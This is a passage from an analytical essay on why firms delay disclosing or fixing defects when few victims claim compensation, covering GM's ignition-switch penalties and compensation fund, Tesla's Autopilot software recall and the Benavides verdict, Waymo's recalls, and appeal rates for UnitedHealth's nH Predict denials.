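| Compensation fund | $594.5 million |
| Forfeiture in the criminal case | $900 million |
| Settlement of many other civil suits | $575 million |
| Civil penalty for late reporting | $35 million |
| Total | About $2.1 billion |

The total agrees with the Gulf Times figure of more than $2 billion, and the $575 million comes from CBS News' *GM To Pay $900M To Settle Criminal Case Over Ignition Switches*. The Vindicator's *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5M on 399 claims* reports that GM itself gave a broader figure of over $5.3 billion, which probably includes the cost of the recall.

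The smallest payment was the civil penalty that Congress had designed for this situation. A car maker that decides a defect affects safety must tell NHTSA within five working days, and GM admitted that it had not. The law set a penalty of up to $7,000 for each violation and counted each car as a separate violation, which comes to more than $15 billion for 2.19 million cars. But the law also capped the penalty for a related series of violations at $35 million, or about $16 a car. A maker reached the cap after 5,000 cars, so hiding the defect in two million more did not increase the maximum penalty.

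Steinzor, a law professor who wants prosecutors to charge individual car executives, argued in 2015 that the total penalty for a series of violations should have no cap. That December, Congress tripled the maximum penalties to $21,000 for each violation and $105 million for a series, and both limits have since risen with inflation. A manufacturer still reached the $105 million cap after 5,000 cars, and that cap would have come to $48 for each car in GM's recall.

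Federal prosecutors could seek a larger penalty because they did not charge GM merely with reporting the defect late. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, published in 2015 by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges wire fraud and a scheme to hide facts from NHTSA. It says that GM staff kept the airbag investigation outside the normal recall process until they could "package, present, explain, and handle" the problem. For about a year of that period, GM dealers sold used cars with the defective switch under certificates assuring buyers that the ignition met safety standards. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM kept to the terms of the agreement.

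### What the compensation fund uncovered

GM initially counted 13 deaths from the faulty switch. In 2014 its new chief executive, Mary Barra, hired Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who had run the September 11 victims' fund, to decide whom to compensate and how much to pay. According to CNNMoney, a bereaved family received at least $1 million, and more if the person who died had a high income or many dependants.

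The fund received 4,343 claims and accepted 399. It accepted 124 of the 473 death claims, about a quarter, and 275 of the 3,870 injury claims, about 7%. Korosec (2015), in *Ten times more deaths linked to faulty switch than GM first reported*, compares the 124 deaths with the 13 that GM first reported.

Nobody can calculate the claim rate before the recall without knowing how many families GM had paid by then. The rate is not 13 out of 124, or about 10%, because the 13 were deaths that GM's engineers had linked to the switch, whether or not GM had paid the families. Jennings and Trautman also describe a run of little-noticed lawsuits over the switches before 2014, and some of these must have ended in payments for deaths outside GM's count.

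The count of 124 deaths is also uncertain. The fund told reporters that its review was "more liberal" than GM's, which rested on the engineering alone, according to Fortune's *Number of GM victims who can receive compensation rises to 19* (2014). GM had counted only head-on crashes in which the airbags failed. In 74% of the deaths the fund accepted, the people in the car were partly responsible because of drinking, speeding or not wearing a seat belt. Feinberg did not reduce any award for this, but a court might have reduced or refused many of those awards. The count could also be too low, since it leaves out deaths for which families sued instead, never heard of the fund or no longer had the evidence. The Associated Press linked at least 169 deaths to the switch. Friedman Research counted 303 deaths in crashes where the airbags failed, but the switch did not cause every such failure.

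The fund shows that at least 111 families had a loss that an independent reviewer attributed to the switch and that GM had left out of its first count. Many of them probably did not know the switch was to blame until the recall. When the most visible cause of a crash is a speeding teenager, people are unlikely to look for a weak spring, and a family that doesn't suspect the car will not file a claim, however generous the law is. A GM spokesman told Fortune in 2014 that the company would accept the fund's total as the death toll. Yet according to the prosecutors' announcement a year later, after the fund had approved its final total of 124 death claims, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths.

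GM could therefore have badly underestimated its payout in good faith. At the fund's minimum of $1 million, compensating the families of the 13 would have cost $13 million, but the fund paid 45 times that. A company that estimates liability from the cases it already knows about will tend to undervalue a repair, because the repair would also have prevented cases it doesn't know about.

### Did GM trade safety for cost?

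The 57-cent part became the symbol of the case, as the $11 change had been for Ford. But Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM's board hired to investigate, found no evidence that any employee had made "an explicit trade-off between safety and cost" (his report, quoted in The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*). His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents. He attributed the delay to people who did not understand the cars they had built and committees in which nobody took responsibility.

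Anton Valukas told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that the engineers' central error was not knowing that the airbags would fail when the key slipped to accessory. They thought a stalled car was a nuisance that a driver could steer to the roadside. Because they classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience, they weighed the price of repairing it, as they would for a rattle or a sticky door. GM's training material for safety reviews did not mention cost-benefit analysis, and staff told Valukas they understood cost to be irrelevant once safety was at stake. Barra relied on these findings when she spoke to employees. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* records that she reported no conspiracy and no trade-off between safety and cost, and that 15 people had left the company.

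Critics found the central error hard to believe. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out that carmakers had issued more than 300 recalls for stalling, and that GM itself had fought and lost a leading court case over whether loss of power on the road is a safety defect. If it is, the engineers did not need to know about the airbags to recognize the switch as a safety problem. In its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the group also complained that Valukas had ignored 2,039 reports of deaths and injuries that GM had filed with NHTSA on the recalled cars. Those reports cover all causes, so the total does not show how many deaths and injuries the switch caused, but they were an obvious place to look for a pattern. The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that he did not examine GM's 2001 decision to use a switch with a short plunger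 instead of a safer long one, which GM quietly adopted in 2006.

Steinzor complains that Valukas put too much of the blame on DeGiorgio, who concealed the new part but did not cause GM to misclassify the fault. Investigators were already treating it as a matter of convenience. Jennings and Trautman doubt that a law firm working for a company with lawsuits pending would ever report that the company had deliberately traded lives for money. They also think that asking whether it did so is too narrow, because cost pressure can make engineers play down a danger without anyone choosing to.

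Valukas wrote that he could not rule out that cost-cutting had an effect. GM had cut its engineering staff, bought parts from the lowest bidder, and made the team responsible for a car pay for any change out of its own budget, including the cost to other models that used the part. The legal department handled lawsuits over deaths, so the team's budget reflected the full cost of a repair but almost none of the savings.

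GM's writing habits made the misclassification harder to correct. According to The Vindicator, the company trained engineers not to write words such as "dangerous" or "defect", and some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want a paper trail. By then GM had spent decades fighting over the 1973 memos, though nothing in the record links the training to them. The result in 2005 was a cost comparison that included no figure for deaths, so GM judged 57 cents too much to pay.

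Ignorance of the defect cannot explain GM's last 20 months of delay. By spring 2012, every affected car was already on the road and GM would have to repair it sooner or later, so the price of the part was no longer the obstacle, but GM could still put off the announcement.

### The 2009 bankruptcy as a shield

GM had another reason to expect that many victims would never collect. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and on 10 July a new company, also commonly called GM, bought its assets in a rescue backed by $50 billion of federal support. The terms of the sale made the new GM responsible for accidents after that date. Claims over earlier accidents stayed with the remains of the old company, which had little money to pay them, so the business now selling the cars was almost immune to those claims.

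After the recall, GM defended this protection in court while Barra was apologizing to Congress, a contrast that Steinzor calls a split personality. A bankruptcy judge largely sided with GM in 2015, and CNNMoney reported that some remaining lawsuits would be hard to win as a result. The fund, however, also accepted claims from before the bankruptcy, and Insurance Journal (2015) notes that many of the customers whose litigation it was meant to deal with had bought their cars by then. People who accepted an offer gave up the right to sue. More than 90% of those who received an offer accepted, including all 124 families of the dead.

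In July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that GM could not enforce the bankruptcy sale order against owners of cars with the faulty switch. The old company had known or should have known of the fault and never told them, so they had no chance to object to the sale. Under that reasoning, bankruptcy protects a company best against defects it doesn't know about. For a known defect, the protection depends on telling the victims, which a company hoping for a low claim rate would rather avoid.

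### The duty to warn and to recall

GM violated the Safety Act, the US law on vehicle defects, which requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA and owners once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. The five-day limit runs from that decision. If a company classifies a stall as a convenience issue, the limit therefore does not start to run, at least until a regulator or court finds that it should have. The consent order tried to close this gap for GM by forbidding it to postpone a recall meeting on the grounds that it had not yet found the exact cause or a remedy.

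NHTSA can order a recall, but according to Steinzor it must first show an unreasonable risk, which can mean arguing over whether saving the lives at stake is worth the cost of the repair. If the manufacturer resists, the agency has to go to court. Its defects office had 51 staff in 2014. The agency preferred to negotiate, and only about a quarter of recalls followed one of its investigations.

Duties are weaker for products without a safety statute of their own. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, which many state courts follow, a seller must warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This depends on whether the risk is substantial, whether the seller can identify the people at risk, whether they are likely to be unaware of it, and whether a warning would reach them and be useful. A seller is liable over a recall only if it fails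 to carry out one that a law or regulator requires, or if it volunteers to recall a product and does so carelessly. Liability for careless voluntary recalls may deter some companies from volunteering. European law is stricter. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required makers of dangerous consumer products to correct, withdraw or recall them, and usually to offer owners a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

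### When a company gains from announcing a defect

A recall costs more than the repairs. It also tells every past victim what happened to them. GM's announcement produced 4,343 claims, and the fund refused about ten for every one it accepted, so the cost of examining them came on top of the awards. A company that knows of a defect which nobody outside has noticed can compare two courses. If it announces, it pays a sum *K* for repairs and the new claims. If it stays silent, it pays little unless somebody discovers the defect, in which case it pays *K* and a penalty *P* as well. Silence is then cheaper when

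chance of discovery < K ÷ (K + P).

For a rough illustration, take the fund's $594.5 million as *K*, leaving out repairs and lost reputation.

| Penalty for concealment | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| $35 million, the civil maximum in 2014 | 94% |
| $105 million, the maximum set in 2015 | 85% |
| $935 million, what GM paid in civil and criminal penalties | 39% |

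If the civil penalty were the only penalty, a company in GM's position would announce the defect only if it thought discovery almost certain. GM's defect came out because one family sued, hired an expert, and had him open two switches. If a company thought the chance of discovery was one in five, *P* would have to be at least four times *K*, about $2.4 billion, for announcing to be cheaper. This is Polinsky and Shavell's punitive damages multiplier, applied to the chance that a defect comes to light.

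The calculation exaggerates the case for silence because more people crash while the company waits, which increases the eventual claims, and juries may add punitive damages of the kind GM's lawyers warned about. But it also understates that case because cars are scrapped each year, so delay leaves fewer to repair. The test for society as a whole leaves out compensation, so the claims in *K* do not justify waiting.

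The damage a recall does to a company beyond these sums is less clear. A 1985 study of drug and car recalls by the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, which Spier cites, found heavy losses for shareholders, including those in rival companies. In 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses. GM's market value fell by more than $3 billion in the four weeks after the first recall, but its sales held up and it made a healthy profit in 2014.

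Companies act as if a smaller recall is worth pursuing. In 2007, facing complaints that its cars accelerated on their own, Toyota persuaded NHTSA to accept a limited recall of floor mats. An internal presentation listed this among "Wins for Toyota" and put the saving at $100 million. Toyota blamed mats, pedals and driver error, and NASA engineers later found no electronic fault. But even by Toyota's account the pedals were also a problem, and in January 2010 it agreed to recall millions of cars.

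### How many recalled products owners have repaired

GM had no replacement switches on the day it announced its recall. It expected the first parts in April 2014 and told owners to drive with only the ignition key on the ring until then. Lara Gass, a law student with a 2006 Saturn Ion, heard about the recall from her father. Her ignition switched off on the way to work, her car hit a tractor-trailer, and she died when the airbag did not open. Jennings and Trautman write that it is unclear whether she had taken the other keys off. GM opposed requests for court orders telling owners to park their cars until dealers had repaired them. The transportation secretary also judged such a warning unnecessary, after NHTSA had reviewed GM's tests.

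The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners had brought in about 65% of recalled vehicles on average. The rate is far lower for ordinary goods. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission put it at about 6% for products already in consumers' hands. These goods have no registration system, so the maker usually doesn't know who bought them, and a cheap item such as a toaster is hardly worth mailing back. NHTSA made GM write a plan for raising its completion rate, with notices in languages other than English and direct contact with owners.

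A company's interest in getting recalled cars repaired depends on how many victims it expects to claim compensation. Each owner who ignores the recall notice saves GM the cost of a repair but leaves a dangerous car on the road. If GM expected to compensate every future victim, it would keep contacting those owners. If it expected few victims to claim, or thought that a driver who had ignored a warning would lose in court, it could send one letter and stop. An over-the-air software update, like the one Tesla used in its Autopilot recall, requires no dealer visit or postage and can reach nearly every car within weeks.

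## Tesla's Autopilot: a recall carried out by software update

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023 by sending them new software over the internet. Repairing GM's ignition switch had required a 57-cent part and an expensive campaign to fit it. Tesla could deliver a repair for almost nothing, but a repair strict enough to remove the fault would also have restricted a feature that helps sell its cars. A software repair therefore has two main costs, delivering the change and making the product less valuable. Remote updates remove most of the delivery cost but don't reduce the loss in value.

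### The fault in Autopilot

Autopilot combines a cruise control that holds a set speed and slows behind other vehicles with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. Before the recall, Tesla's software checked for this mainly by prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. Its closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. The other 467 crashes killed 14 people and injured 54.

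| Type of crash | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 | 14 |
| Car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |
| Total | 467 | 14 |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all, although they had passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing weak checks with a system that drivers could use so freely. It also criticized the name "Autopilot", since rivals prefer words such as "assist".

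The true number of crashes is probably higher. Tesla's cars generally report a crash to the company only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA found that Tesla's system had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on.

Tesla had heard about the weakness long before the recall. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates crashes but cannot order repairs, reported on a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. It recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to monitor drivers.

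### Two million cars without a dealer visit

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) estimated that all 2,031,220 recalled cars had the defect. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. It had found only nine warranty claims that might relate to the fault, while NHTSA had identified 467 crashes. Presumably drivers who crash while looking away don't think the car is broken, so they don't file warranty claims.

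Tesla planned to start sending the software on or shortly after 12 December, two months before mailing the letters the law requires. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records 1,821,966 cars (90%) updated by May 2024 and 2,007,492 (98.8%) by January 2026. Recalls that need a dealer visit had averaged about 65% completion. If every car had needed a dealer visit and each visit had cost Tesla $100, the visits alone would have cost about $200 million.

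The update had five parts, which NHTSA described in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer by accident and don't notice, because cruise control stays on | An optional setting that turns both off together |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
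| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers ignore repeated warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, on two models |

Most of these changes prompt the driver to pay a little more attention and leave the feature itself as it was. Tesla wrote in the recall filing that it had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, yet drivers could still use it on other roads after the update. The first change was off by default in cars already sold, and drivers who switched it on could switch it off again, even while driving.

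### Did the update work?

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a second one the same day, into whether the repair worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override, so all three types of crash had continued after the update. When NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

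Twenty crashes in four and a half months may be an improvement. In the last year of the earlier investigation, to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, about 18 a month. But the 20 were a preliminary count, and many cars received the update partway through the period. A fair comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the new software, which the agency asked Tesla to supply week by week. Crash reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit into whether Tesla was filing its reports on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

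NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the second inquiry. Crashes have continued. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), the agency is examining a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. A driver-assistance system was reportedly on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in November. The crash records are partly redacted, and the count does not separate Autopilot from Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, so they cannot show whether the 2023 update worked.

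### Why a stricter repair costs more

Tesla could have issued a stricter repair at the same negligible delivery cost. The update could have kept Autopilot from steering on roads it was not designed for, or shut it down within seconds when a camera detected the driver looking away. But part of Autopilot's appeal is that drivers can use it almost anywhere with few interruptions, and buyers who like that might choose another car if Tesla restricted it.

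If these limits lost Tesla 1% of its American sales, the repair would cost $25 million a year, assuming illustrative round numbers of 500,000 sales a year and $5,000 profit a car. NHTSA's count includes four deaths in the year to August 2023. At the Transportation Department's 2013 value of $9.1 million a life, the loss from those deaths is about $36 million, not counting injuries. The strict repair would therefore be worthwhile for society if it prevented at least roughly 70% of the deaths, or a smaller share if some of Tesla's lost profit went to rival car makers. For Tesla, even a repair that prevented all four deaths would pay for itself only if each death cost the company more than about $6 million on average, counting both families who sue and those who don't.

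This estimate omits what careful drivers would lose, and it assumes that a driver without Autopilot would not have crashed anyway. Tesla has long published crash rates that favour Autopilot, but they count only crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire. NHTSA concluded that gaps in Tesla's data leave the real rate uncertain. If Autopilot makes the average trip safer, confining it to highways would lead to more deaths on other roads. A stricter check on the driver's attention would have that effect only if it led people to stop using the system.

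Tesla has moved faster on a fault it could repair without taking anything away from owners. NHTSA investigated Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a parked car with nobody inside, after a series of minor collisions. In at least two of them, snow covered the car's cameras. According to Electrek, an electric-car news site, Tesla sent out six updates during 2025 without waiting for a recall order. Improving the detection of blocked cameras takes some engineering time but probably doesn't reduce sales.

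### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, neither of whom had bought a Tesla or agreed to the company's warnings.

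McGee settled with the victims separately. In their case against Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it had no block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, no camera to monitor the driver, and no automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the name Autopilot misled drivers. McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much." Tesla replied that its warnings were clear and that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. It said the technology had nothing to do with the crash.

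In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, making its share $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Ignoring legal fees and the effect on other cases, refusing made financial sense if Tesla put its chance of losing $243 million below about one in four. Tesla may also have hoped that a reputation for fighting would discourage other claims, as Posner suspected the motel with bedbugs did.

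The sum may still fall substantially. Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded to each claimant, but the two sides disagree about which compensation counts. Tesla applies the limit to its own $42.57 million share, while the trial court used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. According to Michigan Public (2025), the parties had also agreed before the trial to a limit of three times compensation, and they dispute its meaning in the same way. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla also argued that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share of the compensation, and that the full compensation should be at most $69 million.

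| Outcome | Tesla's share of compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Florida limit as Tesla reads it | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| The same, with losses put at $69 million | $22.8 million | $22.8 million | $45.5 million |
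| Settlement that Tesla refused | | | $60 million |

If Tesla wins all its arguments about the amount, it will have done better than by settling, even without overturning the finding of liability.

Dividing the blame weakens deterrence, as a low claim rate does. If a different design would have prevented this crash, it would have prevented $129 million of harm, but Tesla's share of the compensation is only a third of that. The full verdict against Tesla, including punitive damages, is 1.9 times the harm. Under the multiplier rule, that is the right amount if about 53% of victims collect this much. On Tesla's reading of the Florida limit, the total is 1.3 times the harm, which is enough only if about 76% do. If punitive damages equaled Tesla's share of the compensation, the company would pay less than the harm even if every victim sued and won.

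The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups in support of Tesla, makes the main argument for the other side. It points out that if the limit applied to the full losses, a company only 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. It also argues that the three missing features were not standard in 2019, and that Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all, an incentive that would discourage safer cars. That concern is serious if courts make companies pay for crashes that no reasonable design could have prevented. But two of the three features were already on the market. GM's Super Cruise, which reached buyers in a Cadillac in 2017, watched the driver's face with a camera and worked only on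 mapped highways.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce last updated *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), its page on the case. A Florida senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but the legislature can take it up again.

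### One verdict among many claims

Condon writes that Tesla had settled many similar cases before trial and that courts had dismissed others. Without the number and terms of those settlements, nobody outside the company can work out its expected payout. As a rough guide, suppose Tesla paid only the Benavides verdict for all 14 deaths and 54 injuries in NHTSA's count. Its payout would average $3.6 million a person if the verdict stands, or about $0.7 million if Tesla gets the lowest figure in the table. The higher average is below the $6 million a death that would justify the strict repair in the example above, though the repair would also save Tesla money on injuries.

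Other plaintiffs may not do as well. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another Florida Autopilot case, a state appeals court refused in 2025 to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages, reasoning that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Plaintiffs also depend on data that Tesla holds. Tesla told the Benavides plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered them. Tesla said its statement had been a mistake, but in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. A family that cannot afford such a researcher may be unable to show that Autopilot was on.

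### Waymo and permission to operate

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, faces different incentives. Its cars have no driver to share the blame, and in California it needs state permits to carry passengers. Losing one can end a business. California suspended the permits of GM's robotaxi company, Cruise, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a little over a year later.

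Waymo filed two software recalls with NHTSA in 2025. The first, in May, covered 1,212 cars that could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by December 2024, about seven months after NHTSA opened an inquiry. The second, in December 2025, concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened that inquiry in October, and Waymo had updated its cars by mid-November, but officials in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars went on passing buses after the update. Tesla's Autopilot recall, by comparison, came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation.

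The permits are only one possible reason Waymo acted quickly. It has only a few thousand cars, all of which it owns or controls, and making them stop for school buses loses it almost no customers. Tesla also updated Summon quickly, though it needed no permit, which suggests that how much a repair worsens the product matters at least as much as permits do.

Tesla does need a licence to sell cars. California's motor vehicles department sought to withdraw it, partly because it considered the names of Tesla's driver-assistance features misleading. The department dropped the threat in early 2026 after Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. Changing a name in advertisements is much cheaper than restricting the software, and the department had not asked Tesla to restrict it.

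## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: when few of those harmed appeal

In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, patients allege that the company kept using a prediction tool it knew to be wrong because the claim rate is low, with only about 0.2% of the people it refuses ever appealing. UnitedHealth denies this. The 0.2% figure comes from a different kind of insurance and is probably far too low, but even at the appeal rate in recent federal data, most wrongful refusals would go uncorrected.

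### What nH Predict does

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, mainly in a skilled nursing facility, which is a nursing home with therapists on its staff. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients. It then produces an expected length of stay and a discharge date. A company called naviHealth built it. UnitedHealth began using it in July 2019 and bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion, so the developer and the deployer now belong to the same group.

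The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the federal health cover that most Americans receive from the age of 65. The insurer receives a fixed sum for each member, so it saves money on each day of care it declines to cover. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's staff ended cover when the tool predicted a patient's stay would end, whatever the patient's doctor advised, and that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who did not follow the prediction. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

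Gene Lokken, the first plaintiff named in the suit, was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after less than three weeks of physical therapy, although his therapist had noted weakness and paralysis. His family appealed and lost. They say they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later, about $150,000 in all.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the tool and the company's motives. Its spokesperson told Hilton that the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that "coverage decisions are only made by medical directors". Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, gave a similar response in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

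Both accounts could be partly true. A medical director could sign every refusal and still, under a 1% target, nearly always choose the predicted date. The best test would be how often directors departed from the prediction, but only UnitedHealth has the records to show that. Under federal guidance from February 2024, an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone.

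### Where the 0.2% and the 90% come from

A footnote in the complaint attributes the 0.2% figure to KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, mostly to people under 65 without employer cover. AIS Health's *ACA Marketplace Plans Deny Over 16% of In-Network Claims in 2021* (2023) lists 90,599 appeals against more than 48 million denied claims. In 2023, insurers based only 6% of denials in these plans on a lack of medical necessity, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. Someone facing a small bill has much less reason to appeal than someone about to lose a nursing-home bed.

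KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million refusals of *prior authorization*, the insurer's advance permission for care. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of them, more than 50 times the alleged rate. But these figures cover all services, and they leave out appeals to outside reviewers when an insurer ends care already under way, as UnitedHealth did with Lokken. The rate is also much lower if refusals to pay a bill count as denials. The federal health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that patients and providers had appealed about 1% of all Medicare Advantage denials from 2014 to 2016.

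The 90% figure has no published source. The plaintiffs allege it "upon information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something they expect to prove. They also say that insurers reverse more than 80% of refused prior authorizations on appeal, citing a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing. Data for 2024 support that claim. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that patients appealed that year, with rates from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a rate of 67% among the largest insurers for 2025. A rate of 90% is therefore possible for one company but would be unusually high.

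Even if the 90% figure is right, the plaintiffs are wrong to call it the tool's "error rate". People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or a doctor who will help. Some appeals succeed because the doctor adds a document that was missing from the original request. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to reverse denials early, because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the plaintiffs are right that UnitedHealth stops contesting appeals once they reach a judge, those reversals don't show whether the patient needed the care.

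The 2024 data are compatible with almost any error rate. Insurers reversed 9.3% of all refusals (11.5% × 80.7%), and nobody reviewed the 88.5% that went unappealed. If every reversed refusal was wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. An audit of randomly chosen refusals would narrow that range. *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) reports that the inspector general found that 13% of refused prior authorizations met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. That audit sampled refusals by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019, just before UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict, so it provides a baseline but does not test the tool.

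The plaintiffs' appeals don't fit a 90% reversal rate either. The first five people in the complaint won two appeals and lost at least ten, and most of those losses came from outside reviewers. Patients who lose their appeals are more likely to sue, though, so these results can't establish the rate for all patients.

### Ten thousand wrongful refusals

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses care to 10,000 people. The number who get the decision corrected is 10,000 × appeal rate × success rate.

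| Assumption | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged: 0.2% appeal, 90% succeed | 18 | 9,982 |
| Medicare Advantage in 2024: 11.5% appeal, 80.7% succeed | 928 | 9,072 |
| The same appeal rate with the 2025 success rate of 67% | 770 | 9,230 |
| Appeals come only from people wrongly refused (2019 figures) | Up to 4,600 | At least 5,400 |

The first three rows are based on the assumption that people with good cases appeal no more often than everyone else, which is unlikely. The last row is based on the opposite extreme, that every reversal corrected a wrong refusal. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and insurers reversed just over 80% of those, so about 6% of all refusals were reversed. If 13% of refusals were wrong, appeals would then have corrected 6 of every 13 errors. The true figure for prior authorization is probably between the second row and the last. That is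 far better for patients than the plaintiffs allege, but it still leaves more than half of the errors uncorrected.

Some of the corrections also come too late. UnitedHealth refused another plaintiff, Darlene Buckner, a place in rehabilitation after heart surgery, and she went home without care. A hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day, but Buckner needed a new referral and waited several more days for a bed. She says her condition worsened in the meantime. In the table, a successful appeal counts as a correction even when the patient has already been harmed.

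### Why refusing pays at almost any appeal rate

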